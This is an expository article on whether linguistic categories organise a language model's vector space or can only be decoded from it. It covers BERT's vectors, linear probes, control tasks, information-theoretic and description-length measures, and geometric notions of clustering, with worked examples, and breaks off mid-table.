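# Whether linguistic categories organise a representation space, or can only be decoded from it

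## Word vectors, linguistic categories and probes

A language model is a neural network that processes text as numbers. At each stage of processing, it computes a new list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for every word in a sentence. Each list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Linguists sort words into categories, such as nouns and verbs, subjects and objects, or the different senses of an ambiguous word. Since about 2015, researchers have studied how the points relate to these categories, mostly by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a word's category from its vector.

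A successful probe does not establish that a language model's vectors are organised by the category it decodes. Nouns might lie near other nouns in a region of their own, or they might be scattered among the verbs, in positions from which a trained classifier can still pick them out. Scattered nouns would be like the botany books in a library that shelves its books in the order it bought them, where a reader can still find every one through the catalogue.

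### From a sentence to vectors

Most current language models are transformers, a design introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Research on the geometry of word vectors relies heavily on one early transformer, introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) and trained to predict hidden words in a text. BERT's base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It is now small and old, but it remains a standard object of study. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used it as the main model and repeated the analyses on four others, the largest of which has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

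Suppose BERT receives the sentence *A small bat slept in the barn*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are usually single tokens, but a rare word such as *pipistrelle* has no entry of its own, so the tokenizer breaks it into pieces called subwords. BERT looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, then adds a vector that encodes the token's position and another that records which of two input passages the token belongs to. At this stage the vector for *bat* contains nothing about the words around it, so it would be identical in a sentence about baseball if *bat* were in the same position.

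The layers bring in the context. Each one performs two operations. The first, attention, mixes information across the sentence. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of *bat* with the key of every token by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and forms the weighted sum of the values. Several such computations ("heads") run side by side, and the layer combines their outputs. The second operation is a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In both cases the layer adds the result to the vector that was already there. If h_i is the vector of token i as it enters a layer of BERT, A is attention, F is the feed-forward network and N is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a steady range, then

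u_i = N(h_i + A(h_1, …, h_n)_i)

new h_i = N(u_i + F(u_i))

Other transformers place the normalisation elsewhere, or run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, but all of them keep one vector per token and update it at each layer. Seven one-token words passed through 12 layers therefore give 84 vectors, plus the seven starting ones. Vigneaux and colleagues also record the vector midway through each layer, after attention and before the feed-forward network.

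A vector of this kind is a contextual vector, which represents one occurrence of a word at one layer. Older methods produced static vectors, one for each word form, so every *bat* in every text had the same vector. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of some 150 studies, reports that each token's vector in BERT depends on the context in which the token occurs.

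How much context a word's vector can depend on varies with the type of model. BERT is an encoder, in which attention runs over the whole sentence. The GPT models and most of today's large language models are decoders, which generate text from left to right and use a mask to block attention to later tokens. In the example, it is mainly the verb *slept* that shows the bat is an animal, and *slept* comes after *bat*. An encoder's vector for *bat* can reflect the verb, but a decoder's cannot at any layer, because it draws only on *A small bat*.

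### From subwords to words

Linguistic categories apply to words, but the model computes vectors for tokens. When the tokenizer has split a word, the experimenter has to make one vector out of several. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) compared nine ways of doing this in two multilingual models. The simplest keep only the first or the last subword's vector. Others take the average, the sum or the largest value in each dimension, and two use a small trained network to combine the vectors.

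The choice of subword affects few words in English, where the two tokenizers split only 14.3% and 16.9% of words. In Finnish they split 67.3% and 53.0%, and the choice can determine an experiment's result. Finnish marks a noun's case with an ending. Ács and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 12 Finnish cases using vectors from multilingual BERT. It was right 33.0% of the time with the first subword and 90.7% of the time with the last.

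Researchers have no fixed convention for turning the vectors of a word's subwords into one word vector. *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) average them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which examines 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters, keeps only the last subword's vector. Two studies of the same model and layer may therefore analyse slightly different sets of vectors.

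### The categories

A linguistic category here is a class that human annotators assign under a written scheme. The example sentence illustrates the four kinds that matter for what follows. The grammatical labels below follow Universal Dependencies, a project that applies one set of labels to many languages.

| Word | Part of speech | Depends on | Dependency relation | Meaning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
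| A | determiner | bat | determiner | |
| small | adjective | bat | adjectival modifier | |
| bat | noun | slept | subject | word sense: flying mammal |
| slept | verb | (none) | root of the sentence | |
| in | adposition | barn | case marker | supersense: Locus |
| the | determiner | barn | determiner | |
| barn | noun | slept | oblique (place, time, manner) | |

Part of speech is the most familiar of the four. Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, including separate ones for proper nouns, numerals and punctuation.

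A dependency relation links a head to a word that depends on it and names the dependent's grammatical role. For example, *bat* depends on *slept* as its subject. Because the category applies to a pair of words, one contextual vector is not enough to represent an instance of it. Zhou and Srikumar join the two words' vectors end to end, so with BERT-base each instance is a point in 1,536-dimensional space.

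Dependency schemes differ in where they place the links. Vigneaux and colleagues use an older set of English labels under which *in* depends on *slept* as a preposition, and *barn* depends on *in* as the preposition's object. Universal Dependencies attaches *barn* directly to the verb and treats *in* as a marker on the noun. Both analyses are defensible, and a model's vectors could fit one better than the other.

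A preposition supersense is the semantic role that a preposition marks. It separates the dozens of uses of a word like *in* (*in the barn*, *in March*, *in anger*). For *in the barn*, it is Locus, the label for a place. The scheme gives each preposition two labels, one for the role its phrase plays in the situation and one for its function, which is what the preposition itself contributes. The two labels are usually the same, as in *in the barn*, but they differ in *she works at a bakery*, where the phrase identifies an employer although *at* is a word for places. Zhou and Srikumar's data contain 46 role labels and 40 function labels.

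The scheme also covers possessives, some of which are hard to label. Zhou and Srikumar discuss the phrase *our new mobile number*, in which the annotators labelled *our* as Gestalt, a broad category for the whole to which something belongs. A narrower category, Possessor, covers things that have monetary value and that an owner can part with. It is debatable whether a telephone number fits that description, and Zhou and Srikumar think Possessor could also be defended. A mismatch between a vector and a label may therefore come from a questionable label.

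Finally, a word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary lists for a word. The noun *bat* has at least two, the animal and the club. Senses divide up the occurrences of a single word, whereas a category of the other three kinds, such as "noun", can cover thousands of different words.

### Distances and boundaries

Testing whether members of a category lie close together requires a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their matching entries. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). One minus the cosine similarity is used as a cosine distance.

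Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), each of length 5.

Euclidean distance: √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Cosine similarity: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

If v doubles in length to (8, 6), its Euclidean distance from u grows to √29, about 5.39, but the cosine similarity stays at 0.96. The two measures can therefore rank the same neighbours differently, and which one suits a model's vectors is a separate question.

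A point's nearest neighbour is the other point at the smallest distance from it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and contains the straight line segment between any two points in the region. On a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the set. Two categories are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate all of one from all of the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. In symbols, there must be a vector w and a number b such that w·x + b is positive for every x in the first category and negative for every x in the second, where w·x is the sum of products just described. For finite sets of points, such a boundary exists exactly when the two convex hulls share no points.

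Even in one dimension, a set of words can satisfy one of these notions but not another. If four nouns lie on a line at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and two verbs lie at 5 and 6, every word's nearest neighbour belongs to its own category. But the convex hull of the nouns runs from 1 to 9 and contains both verbs, so no single cut separates the two categories.

### Training a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard formal account of the procedure. An original model f computes a vector f_l(x) for input x at layer l. Annotators have assigned a category z to each input in a second dataset. The probe is a function g that predicts z from f_l(x).

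To probe for parts of speech, the experimenter runs annotated sentences through the model and stores each word's contextual vector at the chosen layer, together with its tag. The model is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change during probing. Fine-tuning instead trains the model on the new task, which changes the vectors. The experimenter then splits the stored pairs into a training set and a test set. Zhou and Srikumar's experiment used 16,860 words for training and 4,323 for testing.

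The probe itself may be very simple. Li and Subramani use a linear one that they can compute in a single step. They stack the m training vectors, each with d entries, into a table X with m rows. A second table Y has one column for each category and, in each row, a 1 under the correct category and 0 elsewhere. The probe is the table of weights

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

This W brings XW as close as possible to Y, subject to a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a new word's vector by W produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the prediction. The boundary between any two categories is flat. With 17 tags and BERT-base vectors, W contains 17 × 768 = 13,056 weights.

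Li and Subramani also train a non-linear probe, with a layer of 64 intermediate values between the vector and the scores. The probe sets negative intermediate values to zero, which lets its boundaries bend. A probe with more parameters can fit more intricate boundaries, but it can also memorise more of its training set. Ács and colleagues therefore kept theirs to about 40,000 parameters.

Experimenters score the probe only on the test set, usually by accuracy, the share of held-out words for which the predicted category matches the annotators'. The test set contains new occurrences, but often of words that also appear in the training set. For example, *the* and *in* will appear in both sets in almost any division of English text. This overlap makes a high score harder to interpret. Experimenters usually repeat the procedure at every layer, training a new probe each time, and plot accuracy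 against depth.

Each accuracy figure applies only to one model, layer, annotation scheme, dataset and type of probe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ask for similar specificity in any claim that a model represents something as a direction in its vector space, and they use an older example to show why. To complete an analogy such as "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", one method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to king − man + woman. With GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors, this method reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test, but it scored below 30% on a larger collection.

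## What a classifier's success shows

A probe's accuracy measures decodability, which is how well trained classifiers from a given family, such as all linear probes, can predict a category from the vectors. Training picks one classifier from the family, and the category's decodability is that classifier's score on words outside the training set. A larger family, more training words or a different scoring measure can change the result even when the vectors stay the same, so a full statement of decodability names the family, the training set and the scoring measure.

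A probe's accuracy depends as much on how the category is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes on its vectors told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. A black stone is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one labelling into the other. The low score for colour therefore did not mean that the vectors lacked the state of the board.

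### From a high score to an organised space

The argument from a successful probe to an organised space runs as follows:

1. A probe trained on a layer's vectors predicts a category accurately on held-out words.
2. So the vectors carry the category: they contain information that distinguishes its members.
3. So the category organises the space: distances, neighbourhoods or regions follow it.

If a probe beats guessing on examples it was not trained on, the vectors almost certainly contain information that correlates with the category. But a vector may do little more than identify its word, and the probe may have learned from its training set that *barn* is a noun. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Researchers test that by altering the vectors and observing the model's output.

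Even a perfect probe shows only that a representation contains information about a category, not that the category organises the space. Suppose a word's vector has 768 entries, and the first is 1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. The other 767 vary independently of the category and of each other, each with a variance of 1. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the first entry also has a variance of 1, so it varies no more than any other. A linear probe that reads only the first entry is still right every time.

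A word's category barely affects its distance from other words. On average, each of the 767 irrelevant entries contributes 2 to the squared Euclidean distance between two words. The average squared distance is therefore 1,534 between two nouns and 1,538 between a noun and a verb, which correspond to distances of about 39.17 and 39.22. If the irrelevant entries follow a normal distribution, the squared distance varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 78, far more than the difference of 4. A noun's nearest neighbour is only slightly more likely to be another noun than a verb.

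If we multiply the first entry by 1,000, the nouns and verbs form two groups some 2,000 units apart, and every word's neighbours share its category. A linear probe can divide its weight on that entry by 1,000 and make the same predictions as before. The same is true of any invertible linear transformation of the space, because the probe's weights can be adjusted to compensate. A linear probe's best possible accuracy is therefore the same in this space, where neighbourhoods follow the category, as in the original, where they hardly do. With a penalty on large weights, like the one in Li and Subramani's probe, the two spaces are no longer exactly equivalent, but accuracy still does not measure distance.

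### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

In the example the vectors at least carried the category. With few enough words, a linear probe can separate the training set even if the labels are random. Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions, and assume that they are in general position, which here means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. There are 2ᴺ ways to sort the points into two labelled categories. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

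C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. Cover's original formula is for boundaries through the origin and has one term fewer.

Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions put each pair of opposite corners in its own category. The convex hulls of the categories are then the two diagonals, which cross.

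In 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to 769 points. With N points in d dimensions, exactly half of all labellings are separable when N = 2(d + 1), which is 1,538 points here. The share drops abruptly around that number, from about 99.99% at 1,400 points to less than 0.01% at 1,700. The halfway number grows with the dimension of the vectors. It is 3,074 for dependency relations when each instance joins two BERT-base vectors, and 8,194 for a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors.

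A perfect linear separation of a few hundred annotated words is therefore no evidence about the category. It would be strong evidence with a training set the size of Zhou and Srikumar's 16,860 words, because a random labelling of that many points in general position is almost never separable. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern recognition blog 37steps, objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally probable, which they are not in practice. This is a fair objection to using the count to predict a classifier's performance, but the count is still a valid baseline for how often a flat boundary can separate randomly labelled points.

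It concerns fitting, however, not generalisation. A boundary that happens to separate random labels in the training set predicts the random labels of new points no better than chance, so high accuracy on new words rules out this explanation.

### Random features that generalise

A linear readout can also work on new inputs even when the space is not organised around the property it reads. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue this with a theorem, a simulation and experiments on vision models. In place of linguistic categories, the experiments use known factors of an image, such as the position of an object.

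The theorem builds on older work on random features. Suppose each entry of a vector is a fixed random function of the input, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of pixels. A wide class of smooth quantities can be written as an average over all such functions, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A vector with d entries contains a random sample of these functions. A linear probe that gives each entry its weight divided by d computes the sample average, which approaches the true average as d grows. For k quantities, the expected squared error is at most kK²R²/d, where K bounds the size of the random functions and R bounds the size of the weights.

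This error is an average over all inputs, so the readout also works on inputs outside the training set. The features are untrained and are not organised around the quantity. But a quantity that needs very large weights may need more entries than any real model has, and the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist, not that a given training set is large enough to find them.

To find out how much of the space a factor accounts for, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the regression round. Ordinary, or forward, R² is the share of a factor's variance that a linear function of the vectors can predict. Reverse predictivity is the share of the vectors' variance that a linear function of the factors can predict:

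reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − (Wz + μ)‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

Here f is the vector, z the list of factors, W and μ the best-fitting weights and constants, and E an average over inputs. In the noun–verb example, forward R² is 1 and reverse R² is 1/768, or about 0.0013. For categories such as parts of speech, z would have a 1 for the word's tag and a 0 for every other tag. The best prediction of a word's vector would then be the average vector for its tag, and reverse R² would be the share of total variance due to differences between those averages.

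In the simulation the factors are the two coordinates of a point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosines disguises them, and a small network turns the cosines into a vector. Kutluozen and colleagues left some networks with random weights. They trained others, together with a linear readout, to recover the coordinates, either with weight decay, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero during training, or without it. The results at a width of 1,024 were:

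| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Forward R² does not distinguish these networks. With weight decay, two directions carry 99.57% of the variance, and the vectors lie almost on a flat copy of the square. With random weights, the two largest directions carry about 25%, and the square bends through many dimensions that the probe does not use. Kutluozen and colleagues suspect that weight decay works through the readout. Reading a coordinate from a direction in which the vectors vary little requires large weights, so a penalty on weights pushes the coordinates into the dominant directions.

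Pretrained vision models fell between the extremes. The main test used 10,000 computer-generated drawings in each of two styles, each drawing showing four people and two animals at known positions. For DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without human labels, forward R² for the 12 position coordinates was 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the same architecture with random weights. Reverse R² was 0.188 for the pretrained model and 0.023 for the random one. Reverse R² has a ceiling well below 1 here, because 12 coordinates can account for no more variance than the 12 highest-variance directions contain. The pretrained model reached 31% of its ceiling and the random one 4%. On 20,000 photographs of faces with 40 annotated attributes, two pretrained models reached between 28% and 36% of their ceilings.

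Decoding was better in the largest of three DINOv3 models than in the smallest (forward R² of 0.914, up from 0.855), but the decoded variables accounted for a smaller share of the variance (reverse R² of 0.169, down from 0.257). Decoding also depended on the test images. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on the other, the average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65, compared with 0.91 within a style.

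Reverse R² can be higher for an untrained model than for a trained one, so it should not be read as a quality score. On *3D Shapes*, a set of simple renderings of single objects, forward R² was 0.96 for DINOv3-B/16 with or without pretraining, but reverse R² was 0.11 with it and 0.67 without. A few factors determine most of the pixels in such images, so they also explain much of the variance in a random network whose vectors stay close to the pixels. The ranking also flipped when Kutluozen and colleagues coded every factor as a simple rank instead of coding cyclic factors as angles. Because the measure is linear, it gives a low value to a factor that the vectors track accurately along a curve. None of these experiments used a language model, so they show that a factor can be decoded accurately while explaining little of the variance, but they don't show that this happens for nouns and verbs.

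### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had found much earlier that a probe of a language model can do almost as well on an untrained network. It studied ELMo, a 2018 model that reads text with recurrent networks and has two contextual layers. A linear probe for English parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. It was 96.3% accurate on vectors from an untrained recurrent network, which mixed ELMo's context-free word vectors using random weights.

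One explanation is that the random network's vectors still identify the word. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well on words that appear in both the training and test sets by memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise in this way. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data, and used it wherever the word occurred, so *barn* might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising the word and recalling its tag.

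Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 values scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 values lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

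Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from vectors that make the word easier to identify rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

Within a year, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, given that learning words is a large part of knowing a language. They also point out that a control task removes all ambiguity, since *love* must be either a noun or a verb every time it appears, and that a lookup table is the best possible solution to it.

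Hewitt and Liang found that the larger probe often tagged *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun, although annotators had labelled it singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. They suspect that the larger probe combined a sign of plurality with a sign of proper-noun status, which would mean that the category came partly from the probe. Pimentel and colleagues instead see the example as a reason to use a better probe, because larger probes make fewer errors overall and so misrepresent the vectors less.

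A later experiment casts doubt on the premise that only the probe can solve a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the classifier with a prompt to the model itself. This method scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether assigning tags at random keeps the information for the control task out of the vectors. The doubt is reasonable, because any vector that identifies its word also determines the random tag assigned to that word.

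Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to parts of speech. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the control shuffles labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, and average selectivity is 0.284 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Even if that is right, it supports only the claim that the vectors carry a category. Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies, and for a linear probe both can stay the same when the space is stretched until every word has new neighbours.

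### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel and colleagues proposed to drop the worry about powerful probes and define what probing measures. Their answer is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a word's tag T that comes from knowing its vector R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the tags, the average number of bits needed to specify one, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who has the vector. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. If the probe assigns probability q to the correct tag, its loss on that word is −log₂ q bits. Its average loss on held-out words estimates its expected loss, which cannot be lower than H(T | R). The best probe gives the tightest limit, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the category.

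If no two word occurrences share exactly the same vector, a sentence's vectors determine the sentence. Under this definition, they therefore contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the text does, and BERT cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues call this consequence cynical. An experimenter can still estimate how much the context contributes beyond the identity of the word. Pimentel and colleagues did so for multilingual BERT in 11 languages, with static fastText vectors as the baseline. English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and a probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy.

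BERT did better in only five of the languages. In theory it can't do worse, because a contextual vector that identifies its word contains all the information in a static vector for that word. The negative results come from probes that had too little data to extract this information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that research should study how easily information can be extracted rather than how much there is, though they did not try to define ease of extraction.

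*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), a reply, narrowed the dispute over controls. It argues, from theory and experiment, that controlling the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to controlling the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues do, if the control is random. It recommends using either control rather than relying on a probe's cross-entropy alone.

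Mutual information gives an exact meaning to the claim that the vectors carry the category, but this claim doesn't describe how the vectors are arranged. Any one-to-one mapping of the space, linear or not, leaves mutual information unchanged. If every vector were moved to its own random new location, destroying all the old neighbourhoods, an ideal probe could still recover the category as well as before.

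### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of effort that treats probing as a transmission problem. A sender has the words' vectors and their tags, and must send the tags in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the vectors. The message is shorter when the relation between vectors and tags is more regular.

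In online coding, the easier version to run, the sender transmits the tags in blocks. The first block, 0.1% of the data, is sent without a model and takes log₂ K bits per tag, where K is the number of distinct tags. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, in which a tag with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A tag predicted at 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one predicted at 0.99 takes about 0.015. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far. A probe that learns the category from a few words produces a shorter total than one that needs most of the data, even if both reach the same accuracy. A second version encodes the probe's weights explicitly and adds bits for their complexity.

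Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. On ELMo's context-free vectors, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Taken at face value, this would mean that the vectors encode the random tags better. The online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits), as it should be. Across ten combinations of probe size and depth, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length never did.

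Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment on parts of speech, replacing the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones lowered accuracy on the first contextual layer from 97.8% to 95.7% and raised the code length from 192 to 294 kilobits. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses such probes.

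Pimentel and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month later, cite Voita and Titov in granting that better representations should make probes easier to learn, but they hold that ease of extraction needs a more rigorous definition. Every method that trains a probe also faces the criticism, reported in *Bird's Eye* (2021), that the probe's decisions often rest on spurious regularities in its training set. A code length computed from such a probe reflects those regularities too. Zhou and Srikumar make a related complaint, that probe results are unstable, which led them to do without a classifier.

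Of these measures, description length responds most to the layout of the space. In the noun–verb example, stretching the first entry would let a probe find it from fewer words, which would shorten the code. But the code is short even without the stretching. A probe needs several thousand words to find the one relevant entry out of 768, a small part of a training set like Voita and Titov's, which had 950,028 words. The remaining tags would then take almost no bits to send, although nearly half of the nouns would still have a verb as their nearest neighbour.

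## What it means for a category to organise a space

Probe accuracy, selectivity and description length all evaluate a classifier. A claim that a category organises the space is about the positions of the points, so anyone making it has to specify which feature of those positions corresponds to the category. Researchers use at least five such features, and a space can have one of them without the others.

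### Five kinds of organisation

Suppose annotators have given each point in a finite set one category.

The categories occupy separable regions if every two of them are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them and their convex hulls share no points. If the boundary could curve freely, any two finite sets with no points in common would count as separable.

Categories form compact clusters if the distances between them are large relative to the spread within them. In the strict form of this condition, any two members of the same category are closer together than any two members of different categories. Real vectors rarely come close to satisfying the strict form, so researchers compare average distances instead.

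Neighbourhoods are pure if the k nearest neighbours of every point belong to the same category as that point. Purity depends on k and is possible only if every category has more than k members.

The nearest-neighbour graph links each point to its k closest points. A category is connected in this graph if any two of its members have a path between them that stays inside the category. Convexity in the graph is stricter, since the shortest path must also stay inside. This differs from ordinary convexity because a shortest path through the graph can bend around points that a straight line would hit.

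Finally, the distances between categories may match how closely the categories are related linguistically. If proper nouns are grammatically closer to common nouns than to verbs, their vectors should also be closer to those of common nouns. Testing this requires at least three categories and an independent criterion for how closely they are related. One way to test it is to compare the distances between the categories' average vectors, or centroids.

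### Which properties imply which

Strict compactness is the most demanding of the first four. If every word is closer to all members of its own category than to any outsider, its nearest neighbours must be members, provided that k is smaller than the category. Separability follows as well. Suppose the convex hulls of categories A and B shared a point p. Then p would be a weighted average of points a in A, and also of points b in B. With those weights,

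average |a − b|² = average |a − p|² + average |b − p|²

= ½ average |a − a′|² + ½ average |b − b′|²

where a′ and b′ are second points drawn from A and B with the same weights. The left side averages squared distances between the categories, and the last line averages squared distances within them. Strict compactness makes the left side larger, so no such p can exist.

Complete purity, where every point's k nearest neighbours share its category, implies less. The nearest-neighbour graph with the same k then has no links between categories, so no path between two members can leave their category. But some members may have no path between them, because the category may consist of several disconnected groups.

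The remaining implications fail. The table gives counterexamples with two categories of 100 words each and k = 10.

| Arrangement | Linearly separable | Strictly compact | Neighbourhood purity | Both categories connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters, far apart | yes | yes | 100% | yes |
| Tight clusters at the corners of a triangle, two of them sharing a category | yes | no | 100% | no |
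| Tight clusters at the corners of a square, opposite corners sharing a category | no | no | 100% | no |
| An evenly spaced ring around a tight cluster | no | no | 100% | yes |
| Two long parallel rows, close together | yes | no | about 50% | yes |

In the square, the nouns could be split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the verbs between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each word's nearest neighbours would then belong to its own category, but the convex hulls of the two categories would cross in the middle. Both centroids would lie at (0, 0), so comparing them would show no difference between nouns and verbs.

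When the nouns form a ring with the verbs at its centre, each noun is closer on average to the verbs (about one radius away) than to the other nouns (1.27 radii away), even though its ten nearest neighbours are all nouns. If the two categories instead form parallel rows, and the gap between the rows is smaller than the spacing within them, every word's nearest neighbour is in the other category, even though a flat boundary still separates the two categories perfectly.

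Linguistic relatedness is independent of the other four properties. Clusters can be tight and well separated but in an order that makes no grammatical sense, for example with adverbs between common and proper nouns. The centroids can also be in the right order while the words around them overlap so much that none of the other properties holds.

### One clean axis and 99 noisy ones

A smaller version of the earlier noun–verb example shows how much of a perfectly decodable category can reach the neighbourhoods. Nouns sit at +1 and verbs at −1 on one clean axis, and another 99 axes contain normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. A linear classifier is again perfect, and the squared distances follow from the same sum as before:

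Expected squared distance within a category: 99 × 2 = 198

Expected squared distance between categories: 99 × 2 + 4 = 202

Standard deviation in both cases: √(99 × 8) ≈ 28

The gap of 4 is about a seventh of a standard deviation. With m noise axes, the gap is √(2/m) standard deviations, so adding noise axes shrinks it relative to the spread, while the classifier remains perfect.

A randomly chosen noun is closer to another random noun than to a random verb about 55% of the time. The effect is somewhat stronger for nearest neighbours, because picking the closest of many words magnifies a small advantage. In a sample of 500 nouns and 500 verbs, roughly two thirds of the words have a nearest neighbour of their own category, compared with half if category had no effect. Category therefore has a weak effect on which words are neighbours and hardly any on the overall shape of the data, since the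 noun and verb centroids are 2 apart and a typical word is about 10 from its own centroid.

On the clean axis alone, the same words form two perfectly compact clusters. They are therefore organised by part of speech in that one-dimensional subspace but barely in the full space, so a claim of organisation has to specify both the space and the measure.

### Measuring spread

The generalised discrimination value (GDV), introduced in *How deep is deep enough?* (2018), puts a number on average compactness. The calculation first rescales each axis to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ½, so that no axis dominates merely because its numbers are large. Then, for D axes,

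GDV = (mean distance within categories − mean distance between categories) / √D

The value is 0 when the categories overlap completely and becomes more negative as they separate. *Extracting continuous sleep depth from EEG data without machine learning* (2023), which applies the measure to brain recordings, describes −1 as very strong separation. For two equally common categories, −1 is the lowest possible value, and they reach it only if all members of each category coincide. For four equally common categories, the lowest possible value is about −0.82.

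In the artificial data of *How deep is deep enough?*, two round clusters with centres about seven standard deviations apart score −0.72. When the centres are only 1.4 standard deviations apart, the clusters overlap and score −0.14. The example with 99 noise axes scores about −0.007, because points in different categories are on average only 1% farther apart than points in the same category.

A GDV is not a reliable measure of separability. The square with opposite corners in the same category scores about −0.21, better than the overlapping clusters, although no flat boundary can separate its categories. Its score is negative because half the pairs of points within each category are in the same corner, and so very close together.

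### Constructions in BERT

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, computed both a probe's accuracy and the GDV at every layer of BERT. Their categories are argument structure constructions, sentence patterns that contribute a meaning of their own:

| Construction | Example | Meaning of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red | an action changes something's state |
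| Caused-motion | He pushed the cart into the garage | an action moves something along a path |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book | someone transfers something to a recipient |
| *Way* | He fought his way to the top | someone makes progress by means of an action |

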